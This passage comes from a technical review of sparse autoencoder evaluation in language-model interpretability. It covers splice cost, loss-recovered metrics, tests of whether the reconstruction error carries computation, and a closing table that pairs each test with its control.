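Here p is the original model's probability for a token and q is its probability after the swap. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" 50 percent, "London" 40 percent and "Rome" 10 percent, and the swap changes "London" to 10 percent and "Rome" to 40 percent. If "Paris" is correct, the splice cost is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

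### Loss recovered

Many papers turn the splice cost into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with ablation − loss with x̂) / (loss with ablation − loss with x)

A score of 100 percent means that the swap did no damage, and 0 means that it did as much damage as ablating the activation. The ablation usually sets the activation to zero (zero ablation), which makes the score easy to inflate. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed so far, so the loss becomes very high and almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

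Suppose the original loss is 2.5 nats, the loss with the reconstruction x̂ is 3.0 and the loss with zero ablation is 12.5. Loss recovered is 9.5 / 10, or 95 percent, although the correct token's probability has fallen by 39 percent. If the baseline is instead mean ablation, with a loss of 7.5, the same reconstruction scores 90 percent.

Real dictionaries get similar scores. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained an ordinary TopK SAE on the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The SAE recovered 94.5 percent of the loss, and splicing in its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.389 nats, which lowers the correct token's probability by about a third.

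For this reason, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mean ablation, which is less disruptive. Some papers still use zero ablation, including *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### The cost in training compute

In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed instead measuring how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss as the one containing the reconstructions. For their 16-million-feature dictionary in GPT-4, they estimated this at 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2 percent on loss recovered with zero ablation.

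Both figures describe the same damage, but they look very different because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.2 nats, splicing in reconstructions that raise it by 0.2 nats cancels that gain. The same increase takes only 2 points off the score if zero ablation raises the loss by 10 nats.

The GPT-4 estimate is now mainly of historical interest and covers only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. More recently, Delisle and Tan measured splice cost at the middle layer of nine open models. Their dictionaries were small, with four features per activation dimension and 64 active on each token. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the splice cost when they removed PC1, the direction of greatest variance, before training and restored it afterward.

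| Model | Variance outside PC1 left unexplained | Splice cost (nats) | Splice cost with PC1 handled separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 11.3% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| GPT-2 | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |

Replacing activations with the ordinary dictionaries' reconstructions lowered the correct token's probability by 8 to 21 percent across all nine models. The size of the reconstruction error, even outside PC1, poorly predicts this drop. The Pythia-70M dictionary left the least variance unexplained of the nine but caused the second-largest drop.

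Changes within one model can also affect the two measures differently. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs throughout two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the smaller one, raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions after the swap. Reconstructions of attention outputs did more damage than those of MLP outputs or the residual stream. Gao and colleagues likewise found that, at the same squared error, TopK dictionaries damaged GPT-2's predictions less than dictionaries with other selection rules.

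*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) applied the same test outside language models, to PatchCore, a system that detects anomalies in images. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random anomalous example above a random normal one. Leaving out the SAE's error lowered AUROC from 0.872 to 0.837. Editing features in the reconstruction raised it to at most 0.855, still below the original detector's score.

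### The dispute over "pathological" errors

When splicing in a reconstruction makes a model's predictions worse, the drop is hard to interpret without knowing how much damage any error of that size would do. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee compared each reconstruction in GPT-2 small with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The gap remained when he changed a single token's activation, so it did not come only from errors adding up across the text. Shrinkage did not explain it either. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that SAEs might be missing important parts of what the model represents.

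His random points were isotropic, meaning every direction was equally likely. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model is probably more sensitive to the directions it uses. Suppose it responds to only a tenth of the dimensions. Isotropic noise of length 10 has a tenth of its squared length there, so the part that affects the model has a length of about 3.2. An error of the same length confined to those dimensions affects the model with its full length of 10. If the effect grows with the square of the length, the error has ten times the effect of the noise, even if it is random within those dimensions.

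Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, looked for a fairer comparison. Earlier work by Heimersheim and Mendel had moved an activation x toward another real activation, or toward a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. But moving x toward a point a, in the direction a − x, removes some of x as well as adding some of a. The removal seems especially disruptive, since earlier experiments by Jack Lindsey found that setting a feature to zero had a much larger effect than doubling it.

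Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference a₁ − a₂ between two activations other than x as noise. The two were either real activations or random vectors with matching mean and covariance. In about two million tokens of text, both kinds of noise disturbed GPT-2 small far more than isotropic noise did. Their effects were generally close to those of SAE reconstructions at the same distance from x. At layer 6, the random version matched several SAEs with different L0 values almost exactly. At other layers the match varied considerably, and the researchers did not determine why.

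The choice of noise determines what a comparison can show. SAE errors are more harmful than isotropic noise, which changes the activation in an arbitrary direction, but the same could be true of almost any vector that resembles a real activation. Lee and Heimersheim's noise makes arbitrary changes along directions the model uses. On average, SAE errors are mostly no worse than this noise, which removes the main reason for thinking that they are unusually harmful.

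This finding still fits the view that ε contains real features. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features. An error made of features that the dictionary missed would be one too, so it should do roughly as much damage as this noise. Engels and colleagues' evidence that about half of ε is linearly predictable from x also fits this view.

There is also a case for a harsher baseline. A reconstruction that misses a feature removes part of x, but Lee and Heimersheim designed their noise to avoid doing this. SAE errors might look mild compared with noise that also removes part of x.

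The effect of a change also depends on its length. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved activations at an early layer toward a target in 100 small steps and measured the effect at the final layer. The final activations hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly. The steepest change came after 41 steps on average when the target was a real activation, and after 52 when it was a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Two kinds of error could therefore have similarly small effects when both are short, but very different effects at a length where only one causes the abrupt change.

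Giglemiani and colleagues also built artificial activations from SAE features. When they replaced each active feature with another that fired about equally often, the steepest change came after 50 steps, much as it did for random points. When they also matched how similar the features were to the strongest one, it came after 43 steps, about as late as for real activations. Even the artificial activations matched in both ways were less resistant to small changes than real ones. The way features combine therefore affects the model, and a list of active features omits some of that information.

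### Certificates and the growth of errors

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turned the substitution test into a mathematical guarantee, or certificate. They first collect the features that fire on a set of calibration text, then allow the reconstruction to use only those. Apart from a margin for the limited amount of test text, the certificate is

original model's loss ≤ loss after the swap + average absolute change in loss + Δ × η

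where η is the chance that a new passage needs a feature outside the collection, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. If a dictionary preserves the model's predictions well, the right-hand side is only a little above the original loss.

A researcher can measure and bound the original model's loss directly, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this gives a tighter result. Their certificate instead tests whether the reconstructions keep enough information to support any conclusion about the model. It counts most of the damage twice, because any loss added by swapping in the reconstructions raises both the loss after the swap and the average change. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the original loss is 5.29 bits and the swap adds 0.92, so with unlimited test text the certificate would be about 7.17.

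They set a low bar for counting a certificate as informative, which is that it must be below the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens (16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B). The table below shows how the model performs after the swap at five of the eight layers they tested.

| Layer | Loss after the swap (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Same top token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 12.05 | 0.8% |
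| 12 | 12.13 | 7.70 | 14.7% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.87 | 36.2% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 3.06 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 1.11 | 67.0% |

Layer 20 can pass certification even though replacing its activations with reconstructions changes the model's top token nearly two-thirds of the time. Layers 4 to 16 would fail even their less demanding certificate, no matter how much test text the researchers used.

In one example, the prompt states that every violinist is a musician, that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira is a violinist. It ends "Therefore, Mira is not completely", and the original model continues with "silent". When a reconstruction replaces the activations at layer 12, the model produces an exclamation mark instead. When the replacement is at layer 24, the model produces "silent" again, and the KL divergence is only 0.01.

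Early reconstructions might do more damage because they are worse, or because a small error has more layers left to grow in. To separate these explanations, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal followed the difference between the two runs through the later layers. After the same number of further layers, the difference was larger for early reconstructions than for late ones, so the number of remaining layers can't be the whole explanation. The difference also grew sharply after a swap at layer 4 or 8, but stayed nearly flat after one at layer 24 or later. Llama-3-8B's late layers therefore had better reconstructions and also amplified errors less.

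At layer 16, the swap raised the loss by a suspiciously large 5.43 bits, or about 3.8 nats. Splicing in Delisle and Tan's dictionary for the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, raised the loss by 0.089 nats. The texts and dictionaries differ, but a fortyfold gap suggests that something is wrong with Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's reconstructions. One possible cause is that they kept only the strongest features on each token when they ran the test, including in SAEs trained with a different selection rule.

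Other models have different patterns across layers. The certificates for GPT-2 small hardly varied with depth. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B recovered well from swaps in its first two layers, poorly in the next few, and gradually better after that. Zeng and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE at every layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found that the damage from splicing in reconstructions mostly grew with depth, from 0.070 nats at layer 3 to 0.389 at layer 15. A late layer therefore isn't reliably a safer place to use a dictionary, and researchers have to measure the damage at the layer they want to explain.

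### Whether feature effects add up

A circuit diagram or a steering experiment usually involves several features at once. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that their separate effects predict their joint effect, because the later layers are not linear. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested this by removing random subsets of the 16 strongest features on a prompt and leaving everything else in place, including the reconstruction error. Ma, Mei and Sala then tried to predict the model's response to each subset by adding up one fixed effect per feature. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in responses that the best such sum cannot explain.

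The sums worked well in many cases. Across three models and six behaviors, they ranked new subsets in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of features raised this to 0.996. Ma and colleagues also rotated the 16 features' contributions into other directions, keeping the same span and total. The SAE's features had a lower residual than the rotated directions in all 18 comparisons. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the rotated directions. This is good evidence that the features are more than a convenient way to divide up the activation.

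Effects were less additive when the researchers steered Llama-3.1 8B by adding different combinations of 16 published feature directions. On 1,400 exam questions, predictions based on each direction's separate effect ranked the combinations with a correlation of only 0.587. Including terms for pairs of directions raised the correlation to 0.779. Researchers who measure steering features one at a time may therefore mispredict their combined effects.

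Ma and colleagues then compared six SAEs at one location in Gemma-3 1B to see whether better reconstruction went with better predictions of joint effects. They measured how often summing the separate effects predicted the wrong direction of change. Across the three behaviors tested, this error rate had a correlation of −0.11 to −0.01 with the unexplained variance on the same prompt, and 0.27 to 0.43 with the additivity residual.

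The second result follows partly from the method, because the residual and the direction errors come from the same fitted sums. The near-zero correlation with reconstruction is more informative, but it isn't very surprising, because the experiment never removed the reconstruction error and so its size could not directly affect the responses. Substitution tests whether the features are enough to run the model, while this experiment tests whether their separate effects can be added. A dictionary could do well on either test and badly on the other.

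### Reconstructions that beat the original

If ε were partly noise that the model failed to filter out, removing it could improve the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues found that reconstructions from their dictionary, ScopeSAE, do improve them. An ordinary SAE reconstructs activations from one fixed layer. ScopeSAE uses the gradient to estimate, for each token, the layer where the activation contributes most to a target prediction, and trains one dictionary on the activations from those layers. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, replacing those activations with their reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20 nats, for a reported loss recovered of 103 percent. An ordinary TopK SAE with the same number of active features raised the loss by 0.10 nats.

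Two results count against the possibility that the loss fell because the correct answer leaked. The default target is the token that actually comes next, so the choice of layer could carry information about it. But when Zeng and colleagues repeated the procedure with the model's own top prediction as the target, the loss fell by 0.206 nats, compared with 0.197 with the default target. Also, with the default target, the loss fell by 0.438 nats on tokens where the model's top prediction was already right and rose by 0.144 where it was wrong. A leak should have lowered the loss most on the tokens the model got wrong.

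Choosing the layer is not enough by itself to lower the loss. When the researchers applied the same rule to separate SAEs trained on single layers, the loss rose by 0.081. No single-layer SAE lowered the loss at any depth. The original improvement also appeared in three other models, ranging from 0.12 nats in Llama-3.1-8B to 1.15 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and it persisted with longer training and with different training text.

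To see which part of the error mattered, Zeng and colleagues split it into parts parallel and perpendicular to the prediction's gradient. Adding back the perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.33 nats, more than undoing the improvement. The original model's predictions therefore depend on this part, even though it makes them worse on average. Zeng and colleagues conclude instead that the dictionary helps by removing material irrelevant to the prediction, but a gradient describes only the effects of very small changes.

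The new predictions are also further from the original model's. ScopeSAE's KL divergence was about 4.5 times that of the ordinary TopK SAE (495 against 109 on the paper's scale). When the researchers adjusted ScopeSAE's decoder to bring the output closer to the original model's, the KL divergence fell to 98, but the improvement disappeared and the loss ended 0.07 nats above the original. They take this as evidence that the improvement depends on directions the decoder learned from the selected activations.

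Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, and replacing its activations with reconstructions changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The loss falls by 0.29 nats, while the KL divergence rises from zero to 0.10. A researcher who wants to know why the original model was uncertain would now be studying a model that is much less uncertain. ScopeSAE also tends to increase the probability the model gives to its wrong predictions, so the same problem arises when studying mistakes.

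Splice cost can't detect this kind of change, because a lower loss counts as an improvement and decreases on some tokens cancel increases on others. A dictionary could raise the loss by 0.3 nats on half of the tokens, lower it by 0.3 on the rest and have a splice cost of zero. KL divergence would reveal the change, and so would the absolute change in loss on each token, averaged over all tokens.

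## Tests for computation inside the error term

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction x̂ usually makes a model's predictions worse, so the model depends on the reconstruction error ε in some way. The cause may be that x̂ alone differs in size or kind from the inputs the later layers received in training. Or ε may carry information the task requires, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A list of the active features omits part of the computation only if ε carries such information.

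### Why ablation cannot settle the question

Suppose a model reads two numbers from an activation. The first is a general level, and the second represents grammatical number, with negative values for singular subjects. If the level is at least 8, the model's preference for "are" over "is" equals twice the second number. Otherwise, the preference is zero. On a singular prompt with activation (10, −1.5), the preference is −3, so the model outputs "is". The table compares two dictionaries for this model.

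| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, singular prompt | (6, −1.5) | (6, −0.5) |
| Error, singular prompt | (4, 0) | (4, −1) |
| Error, plural prompt | (4, 0) | (4, +1) |
| Preference with the error set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Preference with the error from the plural prompt | −3 | +1 |

Dictionary A's error only keeps the level up, while dictionary B's error also carries information about grammatical number. Zero-ablating either error destroys the behavior, but patching in the error from the plural prompt distinguishes the two, because it keeps the level at 10 and changes only what differs between the prompts.

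Mean ablation would also separate them here, because the part of the error that keeps the level up is the same on every prompt. Real errors point in different directions on different inputs, so they partly cancel when averaged, and the average may be too short to keep the activation in its normal range. An error taken from another prompt still has its full length.

Even a successful patch needs a control, because errors also differ between two singular prompts. The control is to patch in the error from another singular prompt. If that shifts the preference toward "are" just as much, the cause is the mismatch between x̂ and the borrowed ε, not grammatical number.

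A patch can also work through a part of the activation that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes an activation with three coordinates. Coordinate 1 differs between inputs, but later layers ignore it. Coordinate 2 could change the output but is inactive on these inputs. Coordinate 3 carries the difference the model uses. With invented values, the activation might be (−1, 0, −1) for singular and (1, 0, 1) for plural, and the output might be twice coordinate 2 plus coordinate 3. Patching from plural to singular along a direction that weights coordinates 1 and 2 equally changes the singular activation to (0, 1, −1). The output rises from −1 to 1 only because the patch changes coordinate 2, which is zero on both real inputs.

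Errors can have this problem because part of ε only cancels mistakes in x̂. Suppose the original activation is zero at coordinate 2 on both singular and plural prompts, but a dictionary wrongly adds 0.5 there on singular prompts and subtracts 0.5 on plural ones. The errors at that coordinate are then −0.5 and +0.5. Patching the plural error into the singular prompt gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which pushes the output toward plural. A researcher can check for this by testing whether the two original activations also differ in the direction that produces the effect.

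### Errors as nodes in a circuit

Marks and colleagues include SAE errors as nodes in their sparse feature circuits, alongside the features. They trained SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each SAE's error ε at each token position is one node. As in other circuit searches, they score each node on pairs of contrasting prompts and keep the nodes that score above a threshold. An error node can enter the circuit only if the error differs between the two prompts, because otherwise its score is zero.

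Marks and colleagues tested four kinds of subject-verb agreement. In one, the model reads "The athlete that the managers like" and has to choose "does" over "do". Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. But this comparison favors the feature circuits because they include error nodes, each of which is a vector of 512 numbers in this model, while a neuron is a single number. So they also measured faithfulness without error nodes, and found that removing the residual-stream errors reduced faithfulness more than removing the attention and MLP errors.

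Some of this difference probably comes from where the dictionaries are placed. An error in an MLP output affects one update to the residual stream, and the stream still carries everything from earlier layers. A residual-stream dictionary reconstructs the whole stream, so without error nodes a signal has to pass through every such dictionary in turn. If each of five dictionaries preserved 90 percent of a signal, 59 percent would be left. Residual-stream errors can therefore matter more even if they contain no special computation.

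The errors alone are also not enough to do the task. When Marks and colleagues left all of them in place and ablated only a few nodes from the circuit, the model's performance on the task disappeared. They noticed that circuits built from better SAEs generally attributed less of the total effect to error nodes, which suggests that some of the errors' effect comes from features a better SAE would find.

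Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, repeated the error-removal test with a different way of scoring nodes. Their method, relevance patching, replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient calculated while holding attention weights and normalization denominators fixed. It can be far more accurate. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, its scores correlated at 0.956 with the effects of real patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Removing residual-stream errors again did severe damage, and removing the other errors did less. The result therefore doesn't depend on how Marks and colleagues chose their nodes, but it could still depend on their SAEs, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reused.

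### Patching and restoring in Gemma 2 2B

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research program, studied these error nodes in Gemma 2 2B using the Gemma Scope dictionaries. They used prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model should continue with "go" rather than "goes". The most important error nodes were in the residual stream at the positions of "that" and "hate".

They first found a problem with averaging faithfulness over prompts. Faithfulness divides by the gap between the full model's score and the empty circuit's, which is tiny on some prompts. If the full model scores 0.2, the empty circuit 0.1 and the circuit 0.9, the faithfulness is 8. The team kept only prompts on which the full model preferred the correct verb by a score above 4, which left 16,433 of 50,538. This lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.833 to 0.526. On the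 remaining prompts, the circuit worked well about half the time and failed almost completely on most of the rest, a split that the average doesn't show. Marks and colleagues' formula instead averages each score over the dataset before dividing, so a few tiny gaps affect it much less.

The team then patched in individual errors from the contrasting prompt. This generally raised the score of the other verb form, as expected if the errors carry information about grammatical number, but the error at layer 24 had the opposite effect. The estimates from attribution patching matched the results of real patching almost perfectly for these nodes, so the team could use them.

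In the circuit Marks and colleagues had published for this model, information about the subject reaches the last token at layer 16, and a "plural subject" feature appears at layer 18. The team suspected that the errors in earlier layers were steps toward computing that feature. To test this, they mean-ablated all the residual-stream errors at the last token except those in the final two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored later features to their values in the unmodified model. If the errors served only to compute the "plural subject" feature, restoring that feature should have returned faithfulness to 1.

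Restoring one feature was not enough, but restoring the top 25 features at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details of the ablation. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect. Much of the damage from removing the errors therefore seems to occur because the model fails to compute a set of features a few layers later.

But restoring those features would help no matter what had disabled them. If they encode that the subject is plural, supplying their correct values gives the model much of the answer. Restoring them might work just as well after random noise had done equal damage. Without a comparison with random noise, the experiment shows where the damage has its effect but not whether the errors contained information about the subject.

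In other ablations, removing errors from only a few neighboring layers usually had a moderate effect. Before layer 10 the effect was small, and faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1. Removing errors from layers 11 to 18 together lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. Errors in neighboring layers may substitute for one another, or other parts of the model may compensate for small losses.

Zero ablation of the errors did more damage than mean ablation, and this difference was larger for errors than for features. The team took this as rough evidence that the errors contain information common to the whole task. But a constant component that only keeps activations in their normal range would produce the same difference, because mean ablation preserves that component and zero ablation removes it.

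### Cross-layer superposition

The team's explanation was cross-layer superposition, an idea from Anthropic. Ordinary superposition spreads a feature over many neurons in one layer. Cross-layer superposition also spreads it over several layers, each of which adds part of the feature to the residual stream. Until the last part is added, the stream contains something like an unfinished calculation. An SAE may have no feature for this intermediate state, which then ends up in ε, but it can represent the completed feature.

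The restoration results fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one in which the errors contain ordinary features that the dictionaries missed. The team found this hard to believe because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same features, even though subject-verb agreement is common in English. They also noted that errors at neighboring layers were strongly connected in the circuit, which suggested shared content.

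Neither argument seems strong. Dictionaries trained in the same way tend to miss the same things, and a feature too weak to justify another active dictionary feature at one layer may also be too weak at the next twelve. An error node combines everything the dictionary missed, so a single shared component could produce the strong connections. The team proposed a better test using a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several layers at once, but their crosscoders had too many dead features to be usable.

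A commenter on the study raised a different objection. Engels and colleagues had found that about half of the error is linearly predictable from the activation, and the commenter asked which half mattered for the restoration results. If only the other half mattered, the explanation could be "boring", because the error would just keep the reconstruction from being an abnormal input. If the linear half mattered, the intermediate states might be weak signals that need several directions at once. An SAE would need several features to represent such signals and would gain little accuracy by doing so.

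One of the researchers replied that an abnormal input could explain why later layers fail to compute their features, but not why patching in the error from the other prompt favors the other verb. The commenter agreed that this greatly weakened the objection, though both explanations could be partly true. The reply is right about what patching can show, but it would be more convincing with patches from prompts with the same grammatical number, and with separate patches of the linear and nonlinear parts, which the two discussed only as future work.

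Zeng and colleagues similarly split ScopeSAE's errors into a component along the prediction's gradient and a remainder. The errors' average absolute cosine similarity with the gradient was 0.010, compared with 0.018 for random vectors. Yet adding back the small component along the gradient lowered the loss by 0.111 nats, so the error contained some useful information even though the model predicted text better with the dictionary's reconstructions than with the original activations. Splitting the error this way on pairs of contrasting prompts would show whether such a component also carries information about grammatical number.

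### Probes on the activation, the reconstruction and the error

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that tries to predict a label from an activation. A researcher can train separate probes on x, x̂ and ε to see where information about a concept is easy to read.

If a probe works on x but not on x̂, the dictionary has lost the information or made it harder to read. If it works equally well on both, the reconstruction has kept the information the probe uses. A probe that works on ε shows that the error contains information about the label, but x̂ may contain the same information. For example, an SAE that represents a concept at 80 percent of its true strength leaves the other 20 percent in ε, and a probe may detect the concept easily in either x̂ or ε.

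The AI Safety Camp team suspected that errors contain logical combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of "Alice made the statement" and "the statement is correct" is true. Their probes recovered these combinations better from the error ε than from the reconstruction, although both worked well. But the error probes initially also did better on the basic facts, even compared with probes on the full activation x. A better score on ε than on x does not by itself show that the dictionary has removed irrelevant material and left the concept easier to find.

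The advantage probably came from how the team trained the probes. They used AdamW, a standard optimizer for neural networks, with default settings. This setup seemed sensitive to the length of the vectors, and the errors were about half as long as the activations. On a wider set of classification tasks, switching to logistic regression improved all the probes, and those trained on the full activation did best. In another test, the team used AdamW-trained truth probes to push the model toward or away from answering "True". The direction from the error probe had a weaker effect, so ε was not the best place to change the model's answer, even though a probe could read truth from it.

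Delisle and Tan used other controls that would also help here. They compared probes on the full activation, the activation without its first principal component, that component alone, and 20 randomly chosen active features. SAEs reconstruct the first principal component almost perfectly, so if it alone predicts a label, a good score on x̂ is little evidence that the rest of the dictionary captures that label. Delisle and Tan also reselected features for each training split when tuning their classifiers, and removed test texts that appeared in the training data.

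Most probing studies of SAEs use the list of feature strengths instead of x̂. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested such probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. They expected SAE features to help because a classifier that can use a ready-made concept should need fewer examples and be harder to mislead. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE probes did not consistently beat ordinary methods under these conditions. Simple methods without SAEs also did about as well at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, two tasks where SAEs had looked useful.

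Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training prompts. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

These results matter for deciding whether to use SAEs as detectors, but they do not show that the missing information was in ε. A linear probe on x works well for reading a single direction. An SAE can preserve that direction in x̂ but spread it over hundreds of features, in which case a probe limited to a few of them will do badly. A probe on x̂ would help separate the two explanations. If it matches the probe on x, the problem is how the features divide up the information. If it does as badly as the feature probe, the reconstruction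 probably lost the information.

Researchers can also probe the scores the encoder gives features before it selects which ones fire. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) does this because its TopK rule keeps only 64 features. If a probe works on these earlier scores but not on the final strengths, that would suggest the selection rule removed the information.

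### Equal error, different information

Two dictionaries with equally large errors can lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this for ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. Suppose two examples have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction changes only the first, to (1.5, 0), and another changes only the second, to (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one feature per example. But with a suitable penalty, each reconstruction changes only the predictions of a probe for the coordinate it altered.

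Squared error also gives much more weight to directions with high variance. If a dictionary can keep only a limited number of perpendicular directions, omitting one with total squared size s costs s in squared error. The cost to the refitted probes is

(s / (s + r))²

where r is the strength of the probe's penalty. With r = 1, omitting a direction of size 100 costs 100 times as much squared error as omitting one of size 1, but only about four times as much in probe predictions. A weak signal can therefore be nearly as readable as a strong one and still contribute little to the error that ordinary training tries to reduce.

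Deshpande adds a term to the training loss that penalizes changes in probe predictions. In one layer of GPT-2 small, this lowered the average change by 10.6 to 11.4 percent across three pairs of SAEs, while reconstruction and sparsity stayed almost the same. The SAEs trained with this term did clearly better than the ordinary ones on 67 to 69 percent of a set of random prediction targets, and worse on 9 to 10 percent.

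When Deshpande spliced the reconstructions into GPT-2, the new SAEs changed its predictions on ordinary text slightly less than the standard ones did. But on indirect object identification, where the model must pick the right name, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to five features did slightly worse with the new SAE.

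These results can differ because researchers retrain a probe for each reconstruction, while the model's later layers stay the same. If a reconstruction rotated every activation by 90 degrees, a retrained probe could rotate its weights to match and lose no accuracy. The later layers would still use the old directions, and the model would probably fail. A probe on x̂ or ε therefore shows what information can be decoded from the vector, but researchers need an intervention to find out what the model uses.

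### Errors on unfamiliar input and faulty reasoning

The size of the error might still be useful as a warning sign. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested this with a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on simple children's stories without typos. Their energy score is

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

where s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, fᵢ is a feature's strength and pᵢ is how often the feature fires in that data. The sum measures surprise. A feature that fires on 1 percent of the training examples has its strength multiplied by 4.6, while one that fires on half of them contributes nothing.

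Adding typos to half of the words raised the average score by about 8 percent, from 527.9 to 568.7. When every word had a typo, the model's activations used nearly 30 percent more distinct features. Further training on high-scoring text improved the model's handling of typos more than training on the same amount of low-scoring text.

The score combines error with surprising features, so the rise from 527.9 to 568.7 doesn't show how much each contributed. It is also unclear whether the typos were unfamiliar to the model or to the SAE, because both were trained on the same clean stories. A researcher could test this by training another SAE on activations from text with typos while leaving the model unchanged. If the error then fell to normal, the original rise would mostly reflect gaps in the SAE. The distinction matters because public SAEs are often trained on different data from the models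 they describe.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* uses transcoder errors to look for mistakes in reasoning. The researchers, at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step and used transcoders to build an attribution graph for each step. They then trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps from statistics of the graph, including the total and average influence of error nodes, the number and strengths of active features, and how densely the nodes connect.

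| Type of problem | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, graph statistics | Share of steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 1.2% |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.626 | 0.702 | 6.6% |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The arithmetic result is impressive, but the classifier would still produce many false alarms because wrong steps are so rare. To catch 95 percent of the mistakes, it has to flag 37 percent of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps with 120 mistakes, it would catch about 114 mistakes and flag about 3,700 correct steps.

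The classifier also transferred poorly between kinds of problems. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.570 on word problems, and after training on word problems, it scored 0.458 on logic, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds together largely fixed this for arithmetic and word problems. No single pattern seems to mark faulty reasoning in general.

The error nodes' contribution is unknown. Dropping the group of statistics on node influence and activation, which includes the error-node statistics, lowered the arithmetic score from 0.925 to 0.883, more than dropping either of the other two groups. But that group also includes feature strengths and the number of active features in each layer. Retraining the classifier with only the error-node statistics removed would measure their contribution directly.

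### A protocol for testing the error

A researcher can first test whether the model uses information in ε for a task by patching in errors from contrasting prompts, then use the other tests to identify that information and trace where it goes. The table lists a control for each test and the alternative explanation that control addresses.

| Test | Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
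| Patch in the error from a contrasting prompt | Patch in an error from another prompt with the same answer, and compare the two original activations | Any borrowed error has this effect, or ε is only correcting a mistake in x̂ |
| Remove the error | Add noise of the same length that resembles differences between real activations | Any realistic change of this size does as much damage |
| Remove the error and restore later features | Restore the same features after noise has done equal damage | The restored features supply the answer whatever caused the damage |
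| Train a probe on ε | Train equally well-tuned probes on x and x̂, with all inputs rescaled to the same length | The training method favors one input, or x̂ contains the same information |
| Compare dictionaries by what probes can read | Splice each reconstruction into the model and run the task | A retrained probe can read information that the model cannot |
| Use the error to detect unfamiliar input | Repeat with an SAE trained on similar input | The input is unfamiliar only to the dictionary |
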